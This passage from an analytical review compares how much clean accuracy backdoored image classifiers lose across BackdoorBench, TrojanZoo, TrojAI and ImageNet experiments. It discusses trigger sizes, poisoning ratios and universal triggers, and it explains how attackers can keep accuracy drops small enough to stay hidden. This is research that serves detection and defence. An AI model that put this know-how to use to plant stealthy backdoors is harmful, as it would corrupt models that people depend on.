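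The count includes models whose backdoor barely works. Of the 16 runs in which the attack succeeded on at least 90% of triggered images, 10 lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The blended attack did best by this standard. With a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, or 250 images, it succeeded 93.30% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.22 points, which is well within the margin of error.

As the poisoning ratio rose from 0.5% to 10%, BadNets' success rate rose from 50% to 95%, but its clean-accuracy drop also grew from 0.14 to 2.58 points. The blended attack shows hardly any such trade-off, so the poisoning ratio alone doesn't determine the drop.

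WaNet's results are harder to interpret. At 0.5% poisoning, its backdoor did not work at all, yet clean accuracy was 2.63 points below the baseline. Since the network had not learned the backdoor, the different training procedure is a more plausible cause of the loss.

At 10% poisoning, clean accuracy in BackdoorBench was also 3.98 points lower for the input-aware attack and 2.90 points lower for WaNet than in Nguyen and Tran's original papers, even though Wu and colleagues tried to match published results where the original papers left settings open. The drops BackdoorBench reports for these two attacks are good evidence of what happens with its settings, but weak evidence of the smallest drop an attacker must accept.

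### Trigger size on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the BadNets square. They didn't state the poisoning ratio for this test, but it was probably 10%, because the 3 × 3 result on CIFAR-10 is identical to the one at that ratio. The drops below are for PreAct-ResNet18, measured from the 2022 baselines.

| Size of the square (pixels) | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) | GTSRB clean accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) |
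|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 88.81 | 5.09 | 64.61 | 95.97 | 2.49 | 92.25 |
| 2 × 2 | 90.20 | 3.70 | 90.23 | 96.83 | 1.63 | 93.99 |
| 3 × 3 | 91.32 | 2.58 | 95.03 | 97.56 | 0.90 | 94.84 |
| 4 × 4 | 92.12 | 1.78 | 96.94 | 97.31 | 1.15 | 96.83 |
| 5 × 5 | 93.24 | 0.66 | 97.87 | 97.85 | 0.61 | 97.49 |

On CIFAR-10, each increase in trigger size made the backdoor more reliable and reduced the drop in clean accuracy. With the same share of images poisoned, the largest square brought the drop for BadNets below one percentage point. That square covers 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels, so it is more visible than the smaller triggers. A larger trigger probably reduces the conflict between classifying clean images correctly and responding to the trigger.

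GTSRB shows the same trend, apart from a 0.25-point reversal between the 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 squares. This is about 32 test images, which is within the margin of error. With the 2024 baseline of 98.11%, the drop for the 4 × 4 square is also under one point, at 0.80, while the drops for the two smallest squares remain above one point.

The 0.90-point drop for the 3 × 3 square on GTSRB meets the one-point limit, but it increased the number of errors by 58%.

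For some attacks, a stronger trigger did not affect clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of waves in SIG's trigger from one to five, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 48% to 97%, while clean accuracy stayed between 84.47% and 84.75%. The loss in these runs evidently came from poisoning the whole target class rather than from the waves.

For the input-aware attack on GTSRB, the clean-accuracy drop shrank steadily from 1.23 points at the default trigger-mask density of 0.032 to 0.20 points at 0.096. Attack success was about 97% at both densities but dipped to 89% in between. On CIFAR-10, the drop stayed between 2.92 and 3.96 points as the density varied, with no clear trend. The one-point claim can therefore hold for an attack on one dataset and fail on another, even with the same network.

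### Other convolutional networks

The supplement lists results for the same eight attacks on four more networks. The EfficientNet-B3 results are of little use for measuring the drops that backdoors cause, because the network's benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 64.69% and its training was very erratic. With just 50 poisoned images, its clean accuracy under the six data-poisoning attacks ranged from 54.96% to 66.63%. At 10% poisoning, the WaNet model was 7.04 points more accurate than the benign one and the SSBA model was 8.93 points less accurate, though neither backdoor worked well.

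The other three networks are more stable. The table shows how many of the six data-poisoning attacks had a clean-accuracy drop of less than one point on CIFAR-10, relative to each network's 2022 baseline.

| Poisoning ratio | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3-Large | DenseNet-161 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 24 |
| 5% | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 24 |
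| 1% | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 19 of 24 |
| 0.5% | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 23 of 24 |
| 0.1% | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

The training-controlled attacks kept the drop in clean accuracy under one point in only one of their 40 runs on these networks, WaNet on DenseNet-161 at 0.1% poisoning, and the backdoor did not work in that run. With these runs added to the table, 82 of the 160 drops are under one point.

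The small drops in clean accuracy are concentrated at low poisoning ratios, where many backdoors fail. Of the 160 models, 43 had an attack success rate of at least 90%, and only 18 of those lost less than one point of clean accuracy. The other 25 include seven clean-label models in which every target-class image was poisoned and five with the input-aware attack, whose baseline is doubtful. Without those twelve, 18 of the remaining 31 models lost less than one point. BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 results therefore don't support the claim that a working backdoor normally lowers clean accuracy by less than one point, although an attacker who chooses the trigger and poisoning ratio well can often keep the drop below that.

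The accuracy drops for VGG-19 depend heavily on the baseline. The benign network reached 91.38%, but the six data-poisoning models with only 50 poisoned images averaged 90.83%, which is 0.55 points lower. The same gap is only 0.14 to 0.22 points for the other three networks. If the 90.83% average is the better estimate of benign accuracy, 23 of the 30 drops for VGG-19 are under one point instead of 16.

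VGG-19 also had the largest drop, 13.69 points below the baseline, when the input-aware attack at 10% poisoning left clean accuracy at 77.69%. But in the mask-density test, a model with the same default density reached 88.48%, a drop of 2.90 points. Unless Wu and colleagues changed another setting, the 13.69-point drop comes from a run that went badly, and a single seed can't show how often that happens. Clean accuracy for BadNets on VGG-19 also differed between the two sets of experiments, at 89.36% in one and 88.75% in the other.

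### The vision transformer

In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Wu and colleagues used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides an image into square patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They took a version already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. For the data-poisoning attacks, they put the trigger on the original 32 × 32 image before enlarging it to 224 × 224.

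BackdoorBench also fine-tuned a benign transformer with the same settings, and it reached 96.56% accuracy. This is a well-matched baseline for the data-poisoning attacks, although there is only one run of each model. The table compares the transformer's drops with those of PreAct-ResNet18, both at 10% poisoning.

| Attack | ViT-B/16 clean accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 drop (points) | ViT-B/16 attack success (%) | PreAct-ResNet18 drop (points) |
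|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.58 | 1.98 | 94.11 | 2.58 |
| Blended | 96.47 | 0.09 | 99.72 | 0.43 |
| Label-consistent | 86.87 | 9.69 | 99.84 | 9.31 |
| SIG | 87.01 | 9.55 | 92.60 | 9.42 |
| SSBA | 96.30 | 0.26 | 97.58 | 1.02 |
| Input-aware | 92.10 | 4.46 | 96.28 | 3.23 |

The attacks lower clean accuracy in a similar pattern on both networks, even though the networks have very different designs and starting weights. On both, Blended and SSBA lower it the least, BadNets lowers it by about two percentage points or more, and the clean-label attacks lower it by more than nine. The pattern on PreAct-ResNet18 is therefore less likely to be due to an unlucky seed or a peculiarity of that network.

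The 95% margin for a drop from 96.56% is about 0.5 points, so the small losses for blended and SSBA could be due to chance. Both losses are very likely under one point. BadNets' loss of 1.98 points is clearly above the one-point limit, and it raised the transformer's error rate by 58%, from 3.44% to 5.42%. Pretraining on a large dataset raised the network's clean accuracy but did not prevent a backdoor from reducing it.

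### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

Wu and colleagues present the accuracies of backdoored models on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in charts and on the benchmark's online leaderboard. Readers can see a large drop in clean accuracy on a chart that runs from 0% to 100%, but the scale is too coarse to show whether a drop is within one percentage point.

The choice of baseline matters more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where PreAct-ResNet18's benign accuracy rose by 0.46 and 0.53 points respectively between the 2022 and 2024 versions. Anyone calculating a drop from the leaderboard therefore needs to know which version the backdoored model belongs to. Even with the right baseline, a drop calculated from two accuracies alone has a margin of error of more than one point, so it is better to compare the models' predictions image by image.

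The same poisoning ratio also alters the target class much more when a dataset has more classes. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who relabels 10% of the training images adds up to 5,000 triggered images to a class of 5,000. On CIFAR-100, the class has only 500 images, so triggered images outnumber them by about ten to one. On Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the ratio is about twenty to one. Wu and colleagues kept the poisoning ratio at 0.1% in a small ImageNet test for this reason. A high ratio could cause larger drops in clean accuracy on datasets with many classes than on CIFAR-10.

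Clean-label attacks, by contrast, can poison only images in the target class, which makes up 1% of the training images on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Even if the network misclassified every clean image in that class, the attack would still meet the one-point limit, because overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet, assuming the class is of average difficulty.

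A small drop in clean accuracy on these datasets may also reflect a weak backdoor. At 5% poisoning, Wu and colleagues found that BadNets was less successful on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10. It was more successful again on Tiny ImageNet, where they used a larger trigger.

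## What the TrojanZoo and TrojAI comparisons show

TrojanZoo and TrojAI, unlike Wu and colleagues' BackdoorBench, limited how much clean accuracy a model could lose. Most of TrojanZoo's published drops are under one percentage point, as is every drop in TrojAI's first image collection. The limits may explain part of TrojanZoo's result, and they fully explain TrojAI's.

### Clean-accuracy drop as a standard measure

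TrojanZoo is an open-source platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences, and its 2022 version covers eight attacks on image classifiers. Pang and colleagues included the clean-accuracy drop among its six measures of an attack. Another measure is the model's average confidence in the correct class of clean images, which can fall even when accuracy does not.

Papers usually report one clean-accuracy drop and one success rate per attack. But attackers can accept a larger drop in exchange for a higher success rate, or the reverse, so each pair of figures is only one point on a curve. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time with a drop of 0.3 points, and attack B succeeds 98% of the time with a drop of 0.9 points. These figures don't show which attack is better, because A might also reach 98% with a drop of 0.5 points.

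To draw the curve, Pang and colleagues varied the share of triggered images in training while keeping the drop $d$ below three points. They rescaled the drop and the success rate $s$ to run from 0 to 1 for each attack, then measured the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \tilde{s}\; d\tilde{d}, \qquad \tilde{d} = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde{s} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

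However, rescaling removes the size of the drop. An attack that loses between 0.1 and 0.3 points of clean accuracy can have the same curve as one that loses between 0.5 and 2.9, so the areas under the curves can't be used to test the one-point claim.

The 2020 preprint by Pang and colleagues is also confusing about the areas. It lists values from 0.837 to 0.966. The highest is for IMC, an attack that optimizes the trigger and the model together, but the text calls IMC's area the smallest. This is probably a slip, because a larger area means more success for a given loss, which fits their conclusion that IMC makes the best trade-off.

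### TrojanZoo's drops on CIFAR-10

The first set of drops comes from Pang and colleagues' test of defences, where they also list each attack's results with no defence. The benign ResNet18 had an accuracy of 95.4%, and the figure for each attack is an average over ten backdoored models.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Backdoored accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
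| BadNets | Retrains a benign model on images with a fixed patch | 95.3 | 0.1 | 93.3 |
| TrojanNN | Designs the patch to activate chosen neurons | 95.2 | 0.2 | 99.9 |
| Reflection | Uses the reflection of another picture as the trigger | 95.4 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Targeted | Puts the trigger in a random position | 95.3 | 0.1 | 96.7 |
| Latent | Makes the network represent triggered images like the target class | 95.5 | −0.1 | 100 |
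| Embarrassingly Simple | Adds a separate module that detects the trigger | 95.3 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Adversarial Embedding | Makes the network represent triggered and clean images alike | 95.0 | 0.4 | 95.3 |
| IMC | Optimizes the trigger and the model together | 95.5 | −0.1 | 100 |

All eight backdoors worked, and none reduced clean accuracy by more than half a point. Most of the drops are too small to distinguish from zero. The Embarrassingly Simple attack leaves the original network unchanged and adds a module that overrides its output when it detects the trigger, much like the two-network design that Gu and colleagues described. This attack still shows a drop of 0.1 points, so a drop of that size is weak evidence that the other attacks reduce accuracy. The Adversarial Embedding attack has the clearest loss. It trains the network to represent triggered and clean images alike but classify them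 differently, and these two aims may conflict.

It's unclear how many images were used to measure these accuracies, but it was probably more than the 100 pairs of clean and triggered images per model that Pang and colleagues report. With ten models, those pairs would give 1,000 clean images and a standard error of about 0.66 points, but the eight averages have a standard deviation of only 0.16 points.

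A second experiment compares two ways of making a backdoored model: retraining a benign one and training from scratch. The published drops have minus signs, as do the accuracy losses caused by defences, so the signs almost certainly indicate losses rather than gains. The table shows the drops as positive numbers.

| Attack | Drop after retraining (points) | Attack success (%) | Drop from scratch (points) | Attack success (%) |
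|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.3 | 72.4 | 0.7 | 76.9 |
| TrojanNN | 0.4 | 91.5 | 0.6 | 98.9 |
| Reflection | 0.6 | 79.2 | 0.7 | 81.2 |
| Latent | 0.5 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 |
| IMC | 2.8 | 100 | 0.9 | 100 |

BadNets did worse here than in the first table on both measures, probably because the trigger was fainter. TrojanZoo's transparency setting $\alpha$ mixes the pattern $p$ with the image $x$ inside the patch as $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)p$. The printed formula reverses the two weights, but that would make the trigger vanish at $\alpha = 0$, where the attacks work best. Four of the five success rates after retraining match those at a transparency of 0.8, where the pattern has a weight of 20%. The Embarrassingly Simple attack fails with transparent triggers, so the first table probably used an opaque one. Chen and colleagues also found that a fainter pattern in the training images lowered clean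 accuracy more.

IMC's 2.8-point drop is just below the three-point limit that Pang and colleagues used in related experiments. They enforced that limit by controlling the number of optimization steps, so the drop may reflect when they stopped optimizing rather than how much accuracy the model must lose for the attack to work. Training from scratch gave the same success with a 0.9-point drop, so an attacker would have no reason to accept the larger loss.

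The baseline is also uncertain. Retraining lasted 50 epochs by default, and Pang and colleagues don't mention retraining a benign model for as long on clean images, so some of the accuracy drop could come from the extra training. The drops for models trained from scratch are all between 0.6 and 0.9 points, although the attacks work in very different ways. This suggests a shared cause, such as different training schedules for the benign and backdoored models.

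Across the two tables, 16 of the 18 drops are under one point. Among attacks with at least 90% success, 13 of 14 drops are under one point, compared with 18 of 43 in BackdoorBench. But each TrojanZoo figure is an average, so individual models may lose more accuracy. If accuracy varies between seeds by 0.15 points, about a quarter of the IMC models trained from scratch would lose more than one point, even though their average drop is 0.9.

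### Other datasets and other triggers

For the remaining datasets, Pang and colleagues published benign accuracies and attack success rates but no clean-accuracy drops. If the three-point limit applied there too, it allowed very different increases in error:

| Dataset | Benign ResNet18 accuracy (%) | Increase in errors from a three-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.37 | 65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.97 | 12% |
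| GTSRB | 98.18 | 165% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 92.40 | 39% |
| VGGFace2, 20 classes | 90.77 | 33% |

With a faint 3 × 3 trigger, BadNets succeeded on 72.4% of triggered images in CIFAR-10, 64.5% in CIFAR-100 and 65.6% in GTSRB. On GTSRB, an attack that reached the limit would have more than doubled the number of errors while succeeding on only about two-thirds of triggered images.

The limit also affects what the tests of trigger size and transparency can show. As the trigger grew from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels, most attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10 rose by less than ten points. This result doesn't show whether small triggers preserve clean accuracy as well as large ones, because one attack could have lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy and another 2.9 within the limit. Transparency had a stronger effect on success rates, which fell sharply for most attacks once it exceeded 0.6.

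For triggers of a single opaque pixel, Pang and colleagues raised the limit on the drop in clean accuracy to five points. BadNets then succeeded 95.1% of the time and IMC 99.7%. They concluded that one pixel is often enough, which is true of attack success, but clean accuracy could have fallen by as much as five points. In BackdoorBench, a one-pixel BadNets trigger lowered clean accuracy by 5.09 points.

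### TrojAI's image collections

TrojAI was a research program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and its main purpose was to develop software that detects backdoored models. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report, the test team trained 19,264 models for its rounds, roughly half of them with backdoors. Of these, 6,790 are image classifiers:

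| Collection | Training models | Test models | Holdout models | Total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 | None listed |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 | 1,392 | None listed |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 | 1,584 | 867 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 | 1,583 | 1,835 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 | 720 | None listed |
| June 2024 (backdoor removal) | 287 | 24 | None | 311 | None listed |

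The "training models" are finished classifiers that developers could use to build their detectors. The last column counts models that NIST trained but did not use in the round.

In the early rounds, the classifiers sorted invented traffic signs pasted onto street photographs, so their accuracies aren't comparable with results on GTSRB. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes the first collection, in which each model is a ResNet50, an Inception-v3 or a DenseNet-121 and distinguishes five signs. The trigger is a single-colour polygon covering either about 6% or 20% of the sign. For the backdoored half of the models, either about 10% or 50% of the target class's images carry the trigger.

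Reese and colleagues also describe more complicated triggers. Some work only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others are colour filters over the whole image. One model can have up to four triggers. To teach a network that a trigger works only on one class, the test team often also put the trigger on correctly labelled images of other classes. The network has to recognize both the sign and the trigger, as in an all-to-all attack.

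In the early rounds, the test team trained each model from scratch with its own seed. Later they also put backdoors into pretrained models. They preferred training from scratch because models fine-tuned from one source have similar weights, which makes a backdoor easier to find. A shared source would be more convenient for measuring a clean-accuracy drop, because fine-tuning it on clean images would give a matched baseline, which the models trained from scratch lack.

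One could still compare the averages of the two groups if they have the same mix of architectures and tasks. With about 500 models in each group and a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the standard error of the difference would be 0.01 points, far smaller than in any experiment described so far.

According to NIST's description of the June 2020 collection, all 1,000 training models have an accuracy above 99%, but it doesn't give separate averages for benign and backdoored models. In the backdoor-removal rounds, the leaderboard listed clean accuracy separately for the two groups, but only for models that a defence had already altered, so those figures combine the effects of the backdoor and the defence.

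NIST released the models with example images that were not used in training, so readers can measure the accuracies themselves. If there are 100 untriggered images for each of the five classes, the standard error would be about 0.3 points for one model's accuracy, but only about 0.02 points for the difference between the group averages. Four training models and two test models should be left out because NIST found that a software bug had caused them to be labelled "poisoned" although they contain no trigger.

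### Selection by accuracy

Even a precise comparison of the June 2020 models could not test the one-point claim. Every backdoored model scored above 99%, so any drop from a benign model's accuracy must be less than one point.

TrojAI set this requirement so that detectors would find backdoors rather than bad training. Reese and colleagues explain that a poorly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look like a backdoored one, so they made the models as accurate as possible.

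Later rounds also had requirements. According to the "Leftovers" entry in NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* dataset records, some models were extras, while others failed the release criteria for accuracy or attack success, or were left out for other reasons. NIST also describes the August 2020 and December 2020 models as "human level", a term the June page uses for accuracy above 99%, so the same threshold may have applied to those rounds.

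For example, suppose that benign models score 99.5% and that a model must reach 99% to enter the collection. Planting a backdoor lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points in some training runs and 1.5 points in others. The rule admits the first group, which scores 99.3%, and excludes the second, which scores 98.0%.

| Case | Runs that lose 0.2 points | Runs that lose 1.5 points | Models in the collection | Average drop in the collection | Share of all runs that lose over one point |
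|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.2 | 0% |
| B | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.2 | 50% |
| C | 500 | 4,500 | 500 | 0.2 | 90% |

The collection is the same in all three cases, so measuring its models cannot show how often a backdoor lowers clean accuracy by more than one point. Testing more of them would only make the 0.2 estimate more precise.

The number of leftover models doesn't show how many missed the accuracy requirement. In February 2021, the team used 1,583 models and left out 1,835. The share that missed the requirement could be anywhere from zero, if all the leftover models were extras, to 54%, if they all failed on accuracy. Benign models can also fail, so a count of accuracy failures would have to list benign and backdoored models separately.

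### The early MNIST experiments

One early TrojAI study shows how many models failed a threshold. Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, introduced the program's open-source tools for making backdoored models and tried them on handwritten digits. They put a trigger on images of the digit 4 and relabelled them as 5. They varied five things:

- the trigger, either a reversed Greek letter lambda or a random rectangular pattern like a QR code
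- its position, either fixed or changing from image to image
- whether it was rotated
- the batch size, or number of images per weight update, which was 16, 32 or 64
- the poisoning percentage, which ranged from 5% to 50%.

This gave 144 combinations, with 15 models for each, or 2,160 models in total. The poisoning percentage probably refers to the 4s alone, since they make up only about a tenth of MNIST. If so, 50% would mean poisoning about 5% of the whole training set.

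Karra and colleagues kept only models with at least 95% accuracy on both clean and triggered images. A triggered 4 counts as correct if the model classifies it as a 5. They published the number of models that passed, but not the clean accuracies. The table sums the counts across the three batch sizes for unrotated triggers, so each cell is out of 45 models.

| Poisoning percentage | Lambda, fixed position | Lambda, changing position | Rectangle, changing position |
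|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| 10 | 45 | 36 | 44 |
| 20 | 45 | 26 | 41 |
| 30 | 44 | 17 | 32 |
| 40 | 38 | 8 | 28 |
| 50 | 43 | 6 | 29 |

With the lambda in a fixed position, most models passed at every poisoning percentage. When its position changed, the number of models that passed fell from 41 to 6 as the poisoning increased. The rectangular pattern did better than the lambda in changing positions, perhaps because it looks less like a pen stroke.

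These failures may not involve clean accuracy, because a model could also fail by missing the trigger. But lost clean accuracy is a plausible cause at high poisoning percentages. If a network can't reliably detect the trigger and half of its training 4s are labelled 5, it may also classify clean 4s as 5s. Misclassifying half of the clean 4s would lower overall accuracy by about five points, enough to push most networks below 95%.

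Batch size had no consistent effect on how many models passed. With the unrotated lambda in changing positions, 47, 43 and 44 of 90 models passed at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. With the rectangle, 67, 74 and 78 passed. Training with smaller batches stopped after fewer epochs, on average 14.1 at a batch size of 16 and 17.9 at 64. Training ended when the loss on clean data stopped improving, which favours clean accuracy over the backdoor.

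Karra and colleagues concluded that fixed triggers worked better "while maintaining clean data performance". The trigger's position and rotation made no difference to the number of training epochs, from which they inferred that networks learn the clean task equally fast with any trigger. Both findings come only from the models that passed, so they exclude any network that lost too much clean accuracy. The threshold is also loose for MNIST, where Gu and colleagues' benign network scored 99.5% and a backdoored copy could lose 4.5 points and still pass.

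## Clean accuracy of backdoored ImageNet classifiers

On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, every drop in clean accuracy measured against a benign model from the same experiment is under one percentage point. BackdoorBench reports a drop of about three points, but Wu and colleagues took the benign accuracy for that comparison from a public results site.

### Why few researchers test on full ImageNet

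Wu and colleagues attribute the shortage of ImageNet results to computing and memory requirements. The training set has 1,281,167 images, about 26 times as many as CIFAR-10, and at 224 × 224 each image has 49 times as many pixels. One epoch therefore covers about 1,250 times as many pixels. Computation grows by less than that because networks for large images shrink them in the first layers, but repeated runs still require a lot of it. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, describes its 2020 attacks as the first on ImageNet, three years after *BadNets*. The main evaluation in the 2024 version of BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, still used four smaller datasets.

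The number of classes also limits the poisoning ratio, even more than on Tiny ImageNet. At 1%, triggered images would outnumber the target class's 1,280 or so clean images by ten to one. Wu and colleagues went no higher than 0.1%, where the two groups are equal in size. Clean-label attacks can't exceed 0.1% because they poison only images of the target class, which makes up 0.1% of the training set. The attack from *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), for example, blends reflections of other pictures into those images.

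A backdoor can still work when only 0.1% of the training images are poisoned, because 0.1% of ImageNet is about 1,280 images. In BackdoorBench, BadNets succeeded on 75.86% of triggered ImageNet images at this ratio. On CIFAR-10, where 0.1% is only 50 images, it succeeded on 1.23%.

Drops can be measured more precisely on ImageNet because it has 50,000 test images. At 69% accuracy, a drop calculated from two accuracies alone has a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points. One pair of models is therefore enough to distinguish a one-point drop from no drop, which is impossible on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

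### BackdoorBench's borrowed baseline

Wu and colleagues trained two backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 networks on ImageNet at a 0.1% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was 69.21% with BadNets and 69.24% with the blended attack, which succeeded on 98.59% of triggered images. They took the benign accuracy, 72.33%, from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, and called the difference a slight drop. The difference is 3.12 points for BadNets and 3.09 for blended, or more than 1,500 test images each.

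The 72.33% figure may come from a study of a different training method. *Boosting Discriminative Visual Representation Learning with Scenario-Agnostic Mixup* (2021) reports this accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained for 300 epochs on blends of two images, with a second network learning how to blend them. An ordinary ResNet-18 in the same study reached 71.83% after 300 epochs and 70.04% after 100. If this is the source, the baseline was trained with a stronger recipe than a standard one, and its architecture differs slightly from that of BackdoorBench's network.

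Benign accuracies can differ by more than three points between groups that describe the same training schedule. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a ResNet-18 for 90 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, divided by 10 every 30 epochs, and reached 65.3%. With the same schedule, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) reached 68.49% in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) list a clean accuracy of 69.71% in *IU*. The table shows the accuracy drop that BackdoorBench's result would represent against each of these baselines, with negative values indicating gains.

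| Benign ResNet-18 | Accuracy (%) | Apparent drop of BackdoorBench's two models, on average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 90 epochs | 65.3 | −3.9 |
| Schneider and colleagues, 90 epochs | 68.49 | −0.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, 90 epochs | 69.71 | 0.5 |
| *Scenario-Agnostic Mixup*, ordinary training, 100 epochs | 70.04 | 0.8 |
| Jordan, average of 1,000 networks | 71.0 | 1.8 |
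| *Scenario-Agnostic Mixup*, ordinary training, 300 epochs | 71.83 | 2.6 |
| *Scenario-Agnostic Mixup*, learned blending, 300 epochs | 72.33 | 3.1 |

None of these networks is a PreAct-ResNet18 trained with BackdoorBench's settings, so none provides the right baseline. One more training run, using that network and those settings on clean images, would have provided it.

Comparing the two backdoored models with each other is still reliable, because subtracting one drop from the other cancels any shared baseline. The drops for BadNets and the blended attack differ by 0.03 points, or 15 test images. Allowing for sampling error, the attacks' effects on clean accuracy are within about 0.6 points of each other.

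This similarity is a reason to doubt that the backdoors caused the three-point loss. BadNets adds a small patch while blended covers the whole image, and their success rates differed by 23 points. On CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning, where BadNets clearly lowered accuracy, its drop was six times as large as blended's. Two such different triggers would be unlikely to each lower accuracy by three points and end up only 15 images apart. A shared cause is more plausible, and the obvious candidate is a weaker training recipe than the one used for the borrowed baseline.

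Both models were also trained on about 1,280 images mislabelled by the attack, which could in principle lower accuracy whatever the trigger looks like. But even if the network misclassified every clean image of the target class, accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the loss would have to come from the other 999 classes. Schneider and colleagues' experiments, which used up to six times as many mislabelled images, also make this unlikely.

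### Universal backdoors

Schneider and colleagues wanted a backdoor that lets the attacker choose any of the 1,000 classes at test time. Poisoning hundreds of images for each class separately would take over 10% of the training set. Instead, they designed triggers that share parts:

1. A ready-made classifier turns sample images into lists of numbers that describe their content.
2. A statistical method compresses these lists to the 30 features that best separate the classes.
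3. Each class gets a code of 30 bits, which record whether the class is above or below average on each feature.
4. The code becomes the trigger, either as a black-and-white grid in one corner or as coloured rectangles blended over the whole image.

Similar classes have similar codes, so learning one trigger helps the network learn others. With two poisoned images per class, or 0.16% of the training set, the grid succeeded 80.1% of the time.

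Schneider and colleagues trained one benign ResNet-18 and twelve poisoned ones from scratch. The benign network reached 68.49%, and all twelve poisoned networks scored higher, from 68.51% to 69.78%. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved accuracy. If it had no effect, the benign run would still be the lowest of the thirteen about 8% of the time, so its low score may be due to chance. The twelve poisoned accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.36 points, three times what Jordan found for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Early stopping may explain the larger spread, since it can end some runs sooner than others.

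Six of the twelve backdoors failed, with success rates of 2.1% or less, mainly because a comparison attack with unrelated random triggers for each class rarely worked. The other six had success rates between 74.9% and 100%. The networks with failed backdoors serve as a control. Networks with working backdoors were on average 0.18 points more accurate on clean images than these controls, even though their training sets contained more poisoned images on average. The 95% interval for the drop in clean accuracy caused by learning the backdoor is −0.66 to 0.29 points, so a one-point loss is very unlikely.

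Lin and colleagues made the triggers almost invisible. They linked similar classes in a graph and trained a network on it to generate a faint noise pattern for each class. For ResNet-18, they averaged clean accuracy over models that differed in how visible the noise was:

| Poisoning ratio | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop from 69.71% (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 69.72 ± 0.30 | −0.01 | 72.0 |
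| 0.39% | 69.66 ± 0.20 | 0.05 | 85.8 |
| 0.62% | 69.70 ± 0.07 | 0.01 | 93.8 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across visibility levels, not across seeds, and the benign accuracy has no ± figure. Individual settings varied more than the averages. The lowest clean accuracy Lin and colleagues report for ResNet-18 is 69.04%, a drop of 0.67 points, in a version that compressed the class codes to 40 features. Another version had a clean accuracy of 69.14% even though its backdoor succeeded only 0.08% of the time, so similar drops also occur without a working backdoor.

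Lin and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but without benign versions. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy stayed between 74.60% and 75.17%, with no steady trend as the poisoning ratio rose. The transformer's backdoor mostly failed at 0.16% poisoning, with 5.10% success and 61.62% clean accuracy, so that model can serve as a rough baseline. At 0.62% poisoning, success rose to 75.37% and clean accuracy fell to 61.15%, a drop of 0.47 points that is within the margin of error.

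Neither experiment covers fine-tuning a large pretrained network, which is a common way to use transformers. Schneider and colleagues called this an open question for vision transformers and for CLIP, a network trained on images with captions.

### Attacks through the training code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their blind attack on full ImageNet by training a ResNet-18 from scratch. Clean accuracy was 65.3% with and without the backdoor, and a nine-pixel trigger made the backdoored model predict the target class, "hen", 99% of the time.

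Two features of the attack probably helped to preserve accuracy. The code added no triggers until the ordinary loss had fallen below 2, which happens late in training, so the network had mostly learned its normal task by then. The attacker can also add the trigger to only part of each batch. In networks with batch normalization, a batch whose images all have the same label can distort the averages used for rescaling.

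Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 for five epochs. Its accuracy was 69.1% before the attack. It did not change with the nine-pixel pattern, but fell to 68.9% with a single pixel and 68.7% with a toy figure, which the training code imitated with green and yellow rectangles. The baseline is the network before fine-tuning, so the drops of 0.2 and 0.4 points include any effect of the extra training. The learning rate was very low, so that effect was probably small.

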